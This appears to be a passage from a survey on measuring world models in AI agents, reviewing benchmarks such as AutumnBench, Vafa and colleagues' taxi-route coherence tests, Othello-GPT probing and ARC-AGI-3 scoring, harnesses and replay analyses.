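When an agent's accuracy on unanswerable questions (*b*) is higher than its accuracy on answerable ones (*a*), it scores higher if it has seen less of the evidence. Suppose two agents both answer 50% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones correctly. One has seen the evidence for 80 questions out of 100 and scores 40 + 16 = 56. The other has seen the evidence for only 40 and scores 20 + 48 = 68, although it knows half as many facts.

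There are signs that this happened. Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of correct answer and found that the mixture varied a lot between models. On questions about connections and directions, models could often get the point by answering "non-answerable", because they had not visited the rooms. Qwen did best against GPT-5.1 on these subjects, which account for about four fifths of its lead, judging by the percentages. On locations, where agents had usually seen the evidence, the two models were less than a percentage point apart.

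The results with memory software support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues also gave the three open models harnesses that store selected or condensed memories instead of the full record. All of these harnesses lowered task success. Qwen with the A-MEM memory system had the study's highest quiz score, 60.3%, but completed only 18.3% of the tasks.

The quiz scores alone do not show that Qwen knew more than GPT-5.1. The evidence above does not prove that Qwen saw less, either, since an agent can fail a task after walking through every room. The share of the game's facts that each agent could state correctly would be a better measure of knowledge. Each agent's accuracy on unanswerable questions would show separately whether it recognises what it doesn't know.

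GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that completing tasks and knowing the environment are different. However, an agent that gets stuck early in a large game also leaves more questions unanswerable, which could keep its quiz score up even if it knows less.

GPT-5.1's low score is more informative than Qwen's high score because it suggests that an agent can complete many tasks in an environment it describes badly. GPT-5.1 completed more than two thirds of the tasks but answered half the questions wrong, either failing to report what it had seen or claiming to know what it had not seen.

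All four models did worst on hidden properties. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, because agents try to finish a task in few steps and don't try boxes they don't need to open. That explains why an agent might not know the facts, but not why it doesn't realise that it doesn't know them.

The quiz also tests only part of a world model, because most of the questions are about where things are and how rooms connect. An agent with a good map could answer all of those questions without knowing, for example, what happens when it puts food in an oven.

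### Exploring without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol that gives agents new problems instead of verbal questions. The agent first explores an environment without a goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. This resembles Tolman's experiment, in which rats wandered through a maze before food appeared there. The evaluator tells the agent what type of test will follow but not the particular problem. Because the score depends only on behaviour, the same test works for people and for any kind of agent.

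Warrier and colleagues applied the protocol in AutumnBench, which has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate plant growth or sandcastle building. The agent can press four arrow keys, click on a square or wait. In one world, it moves a grey probe around a 5 × 5 grid to find hidden treasure, and a blue bar shows roughly how far away the nearest treasure is. Nobody explains any of this to the agent, which has to work out what the bar means.

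Each world has one problem of each of three types, which makes 129 in total.

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a recording with parts of the picture hidden, then chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame looks like.
- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without being able to reset.
- In *change detection*, the agent plays a version in which one rule changes along the way, and has to identify the first frame that the old rules could not have produced.

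To detect a change, an agent must know what can happen as well as what usually happens. The bar in the treasure game has a random error of up to one unit, so a reading that is off by two would show that a rule had changed. The formal definition likewise places the change at the first step where the observations so far, taken together, have zero probability under the old rules.

The first version of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* compared 517 people with three AI models. The revised version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has the same worlds, problems and people but five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. It also calls the problems "environment-level queries", meaning questions about the environment as a whole, such as whether a certain state can ever be reached, rather than about one course of events.

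People did better than all five models on every type of problem. The best of the five, o3, scored 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, against 90.2% for people. It scored 44.2% on masked frames, 55.8% on planning and 19.8% on change detection. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so these figures do not measure the best current agents.

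### What the AutumnBench scores measure

An agent can solve some of the planning problems in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* without a correct world model. When Warrier and colleagues tested an agent that pressed random buttons for up to 1,000 steps, it reached the planning goal 40% of the time on average, and always reached it in nine of the 43 worlds. The claim in the paper's conference summary that only an agent with a correct world model can solve the test problems is therefore too strong. Opus 4.6 presumably used far fewer steps than the random agent, but some of its planning successes may still have needed little knowledge.

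The scoring of change detection is also generous to late answers. If the change happens at step *t*\* and the agent names a later step *t*, its score is

1.377 / (1 − *x*e^(−*x*)) − 1.178, where *x* = *t*/*t*\*

An answer that is twice as late as it should be scores 71%, and even an extremely late one scores about 20%. Random button presses trigger the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, so an agent that pressed buttons at random for that long and then always named the last frame would average at least 16% without detecting anything. Opus 4.6 scored 19.8%, which is hardly better. Its result on masked frames is better evidence of learning, because it solved 19 of the 43 problems, while guessing would have solved about seven.

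A low score does not prove that an agent lacks a world model either. Warrier and colleagues tested a program with direct access to the exact rules of every world. It planned by searching through possible actions and predicted masked frames by running the simulation up to 10,000 times, but it did significantly worse than people on all three types of problem. Besides knowing the rules, an agent has to search well and draw conclusions from incomplete pictures, and it can fail at either.

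The human score also needs care, because it was calculated differently from the models' scores. About 20 people attempted each problem, and some made little effort, so Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of people's scores on each problem. If a problem is pass-or-fail, the human score is therefore 100% when only five of 20 people pass. The models had a single attempt at each problem. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem would average 40% if scored like the models and about 95% if scored like the people.

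The real gap between a typical person and Opus 4.6 may therefore be much smaller than the difference between 90 and 40. Giving the model 20 attempts as well might not close the gap, because repeated attempts don't help with problems the model always fails. In 12 of the worlds, every model scored zero on all three problems.

People and models differed more clearly in how they explored. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset as before it, averaging 0.64 on a measure of how closely the two sequences matched, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a simple controlled experiment, because any new result must come from that change or from chance. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people used resets this way, but acknowledge they have not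 shown that the resets caused the better scores.

In some of their written reasoning for masked-frame prediction, models noted that the recording contradicted a rule they had inferred while exploring, but still used the rule to choose their answer.

### Street maps learned from taxi routes

Asking an agent questions and setting it new problems both depend on its ability to express or apply what it knows. Researchers can also check whether its ordinary output is consistent with any single picture of the environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for the street network of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into written routes, such as "north, east, east", and trained language models from scratch to predict the next turn without ever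 showing them a map.

The models did very well by the usual standard. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, meaning that a street led that way. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between a new start and destination 97% of the time.

But checking whether next moves are legal is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, columns are rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move. It would pass the test without keeping track of the discs.

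They therefore looked at longer sequences of moves, using two measures.

*Sequence compression* tests whether the model treats two routes to the same place alike. A driver may reach a corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. Either way, the same onward routes lead from that corner to a given destination. The model fails if it accepts an onward route after one approach and rejects it after the other.

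*Sequence distinction* tests whether the model distinguishes different places. Suppose a driver can go north from either of two corners, but can then turn west only if the trip began at the first. It takes both turns, "north, west", to distinguish the corners. Vafa and colleagues collected the shortest sequences that distinguish each of many pairs of places. *Recall* is the share of the real differences that the model captures. *Precision* is the share of the differences implied by the model that are real.

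The table gives the results in per cent for models trained on three kinds of route.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three models look perfect in the first column. The two models trained on efficient routes usually failed to recognise when two routes led to the same place, and missed most of the differences between places.

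Both measures are strict. A pair of routes fails the compression test if any step in any of 30 onward routes sampled after one of them has a probability below 1% after the other. A model that made this error on one turn in a hundred would pass a single 50-turn route only about 60% of the time, and would almost never pass all 30. The distinction measure also penalises a model for giving a low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. A model trained only on shortest routes is likely to do that, however accurately it represents the streets.

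Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the errors were just random. They reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the model trained on random wandering, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. This second map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors are more than random noise on top of a correct map.

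They also tested transfer by forcing the models to take detours. They replaced a random share of each model's turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 10% of turns, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its trips with legal moves, down from 99%. The model trained on random wandering still completed all of its trips, and it completed 93% when they replaced half the turns.

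This last result suggests that an incoherent map does not always make a model fragile. The wandering model failed half the compression tests and implied an absurd map, yet it handled detours well. Its training had included many kinds of inefficient routes, so detours put it in familiar situations. Incoherence may matter only for uses further from the training data. For the models trained on efficient routes, though, the measures pointed to a fragility that did not show in their near-perfect scores on the practised task.

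Pre-trained language models show some of the same inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4, from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases.

### Teaching a model to answer a new question

A world model should help with goals other than the practised one, so another test checks how a trained model generalises when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this test an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples fit several patterns.

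The taxi routes can illustrate the method. An experimenter gives every place in the city an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trains the model a little further on a few routes with the labels of their end points. The experimenter then asks for the labels of other routes and repeats all this with many different labellings. If the model generalises according to places, two routes that end at the same corner should receive the same label, even if it has only been told the label of one. Vafa and colleagues measure two tendencies:

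- respecting the state = the probability of the same answer for two inputs, given that they lead to the same state
- distinguishing states = 1 − the probability of the same answer for two inputs, given that they lead to different states

Both are necessary. A model that always answers 1 respects the state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force of gravity, which also explains much else. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force acting on a planet at each point of its path.

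The model predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fit the predictions, they found one that made no physical sense and that changed with each sample of solar systems. The model had learned to predict orbits in a way that did not lead it to Newton's law, even when it was given examples of the force.

This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the most general explanation. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned nothing about how planets move. It could predict orbits in new solar systems, but that task didn't require it to represent forces, since Kepler could have done the same with ellipses. A small amount of extra training may also fail to bring out knowledge that more training would. But knowledge that is so hard to bring out doesn't much help somebody who wants to use the model for a new purpose. Vafa and colleagues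 found that models that did better on their probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

### Looking inside the network

In all these tests, researchers infer knowledge from behaviour. They can also train a smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the environment from the activity inside an agent's network. If the probe succeeds on new examples, that activity contains information about the fact.

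The taxi models show why finding the current state in a model's activity isn't enough. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe to identify the current intersection from that activity. It was right 91% of the time for the model trained on shortest routes and 10% of the time for an untrained network, so training had clearly added information about location. But the same trained model passed only 10% of the compression tests, which means its predictions still depended on how the taxi had reached the intersection.

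A probe may be able to read several descriptions of the same situation from a network's activity, but it cannot show which of them, if any, the network uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher expresses the fact being probed. Vafa and colleagues cite work on the board game Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether researchers coded the discs by colour or by whose turn it was.

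The best-known case is Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves and found that a probe could read the state of the board from the network's activity. They then altered the activity so that the probe read a slightly different board, and the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network used the information about the board.

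Training affects how complete this internal board is. Vafa and colleagues applied their measures to two of Li's networks, one trained on artificial games and the other on championship games. Both seemed equally good on the older tests, but the network trained on artificial games passed 98% of the compression tests, while the other passed almost none. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal moves chosen at random, the first network still played 97% of games legally and the second only 5%. As with the taxi routes, the network trained on skilled play learned less about the rules. Good players avoid many legal moves, so their games contain fewer examples of what those moves do.

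A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, questions whether even the better kind of network has a world model in the ordinary sense. Its analysis suggests that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule might apply when a player has just moved on a certain square and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would instead apply one general rule about enclosed discs across the whole board.

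If the local rules together give the right board in almost every legal game, they are as good as the general rule for predicting legal moves. They would be less useful on a larger board or under a changed rule, since each might need separate correction. Using the inductive-bias probe, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks learning a new task tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as alike, even when the discs differed. A network can therefore track the board well enough for the task it was trained on and still make little use of it for another.

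Othello-GPT only predicts moves and has no goal to reach. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, where the goal is to push boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a move-search program, but its network can go through several rounds of internal processing before each move.

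Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity, for each square, which way the agent would later move and which way it would push a box. The probes worked, and their readings looked like a plan that the network extended and corrected from one round to the next. When they altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to take that route. The agent also solved more levels when given extra processing time before its first move, as expected if it used the time to plan.

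Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether an agent plans with the model that an evaluator can recover from its choices. Experiments on this agent provide direct evidence that it represents future moves and their effects on the boxes, and that these representations guide its actions. But the experiments tested only the goal it was trained on, so they do not show whether it would find a sensible plan if the task were to push the boxes away from the targets. Testing that would require changing the goal and examining both the agent's play and its internal plan before it could practise.

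## Records of play in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Researchers could look inside Othello-GPT because it was small and they had trained it themselves. With commercial language models, they usually have only records of the models' moves and what the models write while playing. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, has produced many such records. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and applies his definition of intelligence. In March 2026 every model the foundation tested scored below 1%, and in September one scored 99.9%.

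### Games without instructions

The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. A language model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to format its reply. It has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

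The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green does not mean "go". They rely on more basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. The designers also wanted the games to differ, and they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

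Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that random moves sometimes solve. Later levels combine what the player should have learned with new mechanics, and the designers required these levels to remain unsolved after a million random moves in their checks. Each new level therefore tests transfer, because the agent faces a layout, and often a mechanic, that it has not practised.

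Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private": the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the withheld games. The foundation also released a program that, like the replayer from the key-and-door grid, repeats recorded moves. It uses human moves and scores 100% on every public game. A score on the public games therefore needs further evidence about how the agent got it. The foundation's official leaderboard uses only withheld games.

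### Scoring by the number of actions

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares how many actions the agent and a typical person need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Thinking and running programs cost nothing, because only actions that affect the game count. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. But the text of the paper gives 115% as the maximum, and *Memento 3* (2026), about an agent for these games, writes the formula as it stands here.)

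Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels of which the agent completes the first *k*, the game score is

*E* = min( (1 + … + *k*)/(1 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ)/(1 + … + *n*) )

The first term stops an agent from making up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has three levels that take people 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent completes levels 1 and 2 in 20 actions each and never completes level 3. Its level scores are 0.25, 1 and 0, so the weighted average is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0)/6, or 37.5%. This is below the limit of 3/6, or 50%, for completing two levels out of three, so the limit doesn't change the score.

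ARC Prize revised these rules on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). At the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revision made the baseline the median action count among players who completed the level (the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even) and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that, under the old rules, one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching, and a single poor level could pull an otherwise excellent player below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

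Since the revision, an agent can score 100% without matching the median player on every level, which is how ARC Prize describes that score. If the agent in the example completes the three levels in 20, 18 and 27 actions, its level scores are 0.25, 1.15 and 1.15, and its game score is exactly 100%, although it took twice as many actions as a person on level 1. Forgiving a slow start seems reasonable in a test of learning, but it means that an agent can make mistakes and still get a perfect score.

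### Reading 160 replays

To find out why models failed, the foundation studied 160 replays by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method. The researchers collected the models' moves and written reasoning from the public games and wrote a correct strategy for each game. Two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, then compared the reasoning with the strategy and looked for failures, first within each game and then across games and models. A person then checked the findings by hand.

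The most common failure was to observe an action's effect correctly without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus had noticed that one action rotated the container and another poured or dipped paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

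Misleading analogies caused another failure. Although the designers had removed familiar symbols, the models mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or others from their training data, then wasted actions testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout.

The remaining failure was winning a level without learning the game. This failure matters most for interpreting scores, because a win on the first level then doesn't predict how the agent will do on the next.

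Using AI agents as first readers made it practical to go through so many long records, but the agents may have missed failures that the written strategies did not cover. ARC Prize does not report how many failures of each kind were found or how many of the agents' findings human reviewers rejected. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how often they occur.

It also reports that Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but did not commit to them. However, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers used a separate "analysis mode" run meant to get it to describe its thinking more fully. A model asked to describe its ideas will probably mention more of them, which could explain some of the difference.

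### A level won on a wrong theory

The clearest example is Opus 4.7's attempt at ka59, a game in which the player has to match shapes and push things.

1. On level 1, Opus saw that there were two characters and two targets.
2. It formed the theory that a click teleports the active character. This was wrong.
3. It completed the level in 37 actions anyway, because the level was forgiving enough for moves based on this theory to work.
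4. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing. Opus turned its theory into the rule that clicking each target fills it, and it never recovered.

Opus scored 2.04% on the game. The game has seven levels, so level 1 has a weight of 1/28, which implies a level score of 57% and a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus was therefore not much slower than a typical person on level 1, even though it had misunderstood the level.

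In another game, ar25, Opus understood level 1 correctly. It noticed by its fourth step that the movements were mirrored, and it won the level. But its score for the whole game was 0.15%, which implies only about 5% for that level. The ka59 level, played with a wrong theory, therefore scored roughly ten times as high. Efficiency on a single level is poor evidence of understanding, since it also depends on the level's length and the number of ways to win it.

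On level 2 of ar25, Opus discovered the new mechanic, a mirror line that the player can move, but only after more than 200 steps. It then invented other rules, about punching holes and flipping things, and made no more progress.

Other agents make the same mistake. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) report in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* that an early version of their agent won level 1 of wa30 on the theory that it could push the boxes, then failed level 2 because it relied on the same theory. People may make this mistake too, since two of the ten who tried ka59 for ARC Prize completed only level 1.

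In each case, the wrong theory failed on level 2 because that level depended on something the theory got wrong. This is a good reason to weight later levels more heavily. With that weighting, an agent that wins only level 1 of a seven-level game can score at most 3.6%.

### What the harness lets a model remember

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines attempts by the company's later model GPT-5.6 Sol and describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations.

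OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the model's reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a step it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but the comparison used the same model and the same games, so it is good evidence that the original harness had lowered the model's score.

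Neither setting contains information about the games, so the additional knowledge must have come from the model, which had been working things out and then losing them. This also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that keeps reconsidering what kind of game it is playing may be indecisive, or it may have lost the reasoning that had settled the question.

Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him warning of "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. He thought using different settings was acceptable if companies reported the settings and the cost.

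When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it in both ways. Its Standard harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives these scores on the semi-private games, according to how much reasoning the testers told the model to do:

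| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

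Reasoning effort made a big difference to scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This suggests that in the Standard harness the model spent much of its effort relearning what it had already known. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its working into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

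As in Learn2Play Bench, the design of a harness can matter even when it includes a full set of tools. In early builds of the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the model used one tool to run Python and another to send moves. It would build a model of the game, switch tools to make a single move, then switch back and work out the current state again. The developers merged the tools so that one piece of code could model a level, search for a solution and play up to 100 moves.

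### Knowledge from the harness's designer

A harness can also contain its designer's ideas about how to play. The foundation bans such harnesses from its official leaderboard because the score should not measure the designer's intelligence. Its main example is a harness from researchers at Duke University that let the model run Python code to search its own history. In a variant of the public game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with these harnesses on games their designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

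The example doesn't fully support this conclusion. According to the paper, the researchers had access to only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, while building their harnesses. TR87 is not one of the three, although The Decoder describes it as a known environment. The researchers may have known the variant from elsewhere, but the paper does not say so. If they had never seen it, the harness helped with one unfamiliar game and not with another, and the difference must come from what the games demanded.

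The failure at BP35 also depended on the model. Wu and colleagues used the basic loop of PRO-LONG, a later harness by the same Duke researchers. In one of their runs, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games, including those of BP35. The prompt was the same for every game. It named the actions but did not explain what they did, or mention that there was a character to control or a goal to reach. The harness provided a complete record of play and the ability to run code, but the model had to discover the rules.

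NVIDIA (2026) reports a perfect score on the public games, also with Opus 5, using an agent system called AVO. AVO has a lasting memory, can run programs, and includes a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first built it to speed up software for its chips and says it changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation for the games. If so, most of what the designers supplied was a general method for managing long projects. However, the task-specific tools could have contained useful guidance, and NVIDIA was testing its own product.

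NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from 30% to 100%. But the 30% matches Opus 5's official score, which was measured on the harder withheld games using a harness without tools. The difference therefore reflects both AVO and the easier games.

Designers can also fit a harness to the public games gradually, without writing any solutions into it. For example, *Kepler* (2026) adopts mechanisms from two earlier ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, Retrodict and Tycho. Such borrowing is normal in engineering, but if many teams keep the mechanisms that score well on the same 25 games, those games stop being a fair test of whether the mechanisms are general.

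### World models written as programs

Several harnesses from 2026 have the model write its theory of the game as a program. Evaluators can then read and run the agent's world model, which they can rarely do.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one such harness. The model writes a program *P* that predicts what it will see next:

(*ô*′, *z*′) = *P*(*z*, *o*, *a*)

Here *o* is the current screen, *a* is an action and *z* is whatever the program remembers from earlier, such as how much fuel is left. *P* returns the predicted next screen, *ô*′, and an updated memory, *z*′. The model then works in four steps, in whatever order it likes:

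- It writes or revises the program.
- The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction.
- The model searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a target, without making any moves in the real game.
- The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

In ls20, for example, the player carries a key-like symbol. If the program predicts that the symbol will stay orange but it turns blue, the harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model has to explain the change.

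Models scored much higher on the 25 public games with Schema than with the ordinary coding harnesses, which also let them run code and keep notes. Claude Fable 5 went from 58.7% to 99.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort from 62.3% to 96.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 45.4% to 86.1%. The models could write programs in both conditions, so that ability can't explain the gains.

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

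| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

Every part seems to help. With only ten games, though, the order of the four reduced versions is uncertain.

The records of play show how each check helped. In ar25, the version without a check against past moves revised its program to fit the current level, and the share of all past moves that the program predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The agent did not detect that it had replaced a more general rule with a local one. In ls20, the version that did not check its predictions while carrying out a plan assumed that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. After its first wrong prediction, it continued for 42 more actions, returned to an empty station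 and ran out of energy.

The version without search wasted moves even though its world model was accurate. When it reached level 5 of ls20, its program correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but the agent planned its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

The models discovered each game's rules themselves, using a method the designers supplied. The method requires a program to match the whole history, which suits these games especially well because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. No program could predict every outcome at the sticky door that opens 70% of the time, so Zeng and colleagues' harness would need a looser check in an environment with chance events.

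Results on other benchmarks suggest that Schema is not merely fitted to ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, which consists of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it.

In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Astra learned after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it met a different ice maze in another room. It added the new layout to its program, searched for a route and reached a gem in 38 actions, each of which the program had predicted correctly. This is a single case, but it is unusually direct evidence of transfer, because the agent used a rule from one room to plan a route it had never taken in another.

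### What agents carry from level to level

Programs also let researchers follow what an agent keeps when the game changes. Wu and colleagues traced nearly 4,800 scripts that agents wrote in seven runs of the public games. The agents could carry knowledge between turns only in their files, though they could consult a complete log of the game.

The agents rarely built up a library of scripts and reused them, as one might expect a good learner to do. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level, and the agents abandoned 74% of their scripts before a level ended. Most scripts contained details such as the size of the current board, so they stopped working on the next board.

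The agent usually carried over the rule rather than the script. In the game su15, it wrote a program to simulate level 5 and then rewrote it for level 6. It kept five parts, which contained the rules of the game, and replaced four that described the piece it moved, the other pieces, the pursuers and the winning condition. This split is close to one between general rules and the details of a particular level, and the agent had to make it without being told which parts were which.

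The most damaging errors came from treating a fact about one level as a rule of the game. In m0r0, two markers move in mirror image, and the action that brings them together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5. The effect reverses again on level 6. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. In two of those runs, it then rewrote its program to set the direction separately for each level, and it found the right one within a few actions on level 6. In the third, it only replaced the old direction with the new one, so it was wrong again on level 6.

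That third run still scored 99.95% over the 25 games, the highest of the seven. Mistakes that an agent corrects after a few actions lower the score only slightly, and good performance elsewhere can make up for them. The score did not show that the agent had learned a less useful lesson from level 5 than in the other two runs.

The agents' notes are harder to interpret than their programs, because the agents added corrections without deleting what they had corrected. In one run of wa30, the agent wrote that the player occupies two cells, "corrected" this to one, then went back to two, leaving all three statements in the file. An evaluator who quoted any one of them as the agent's belief could easily be wrong.

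There is less evidence that agents carry anything from one game to another. In early results from *Continual-ARC* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro used 13% less effort with its stored experience than with its memory wiped on games it had seen, but saved no effort on games it had not seen. One would expect this if the designers succeeded in making the games different. It also means that the transfer in these records is mostly between levels of the same game.

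### Astra's notes and its near-perfect score

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". In one game, s5i5, the player clicks on controls to extend, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra invented a shorthand to record the length of each mechanism, the effect of each click, and plans such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2.

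The list of clicks and their effects is the only part of this that is a world model, since an agent could use it to reach any target. The lengths describe the present situation. The plan is closer to the replayer's list of moves and would be useless if the target changed. The example from wa30 is also mostly position and plan. In it, Astra noted the turn number, the player's location, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

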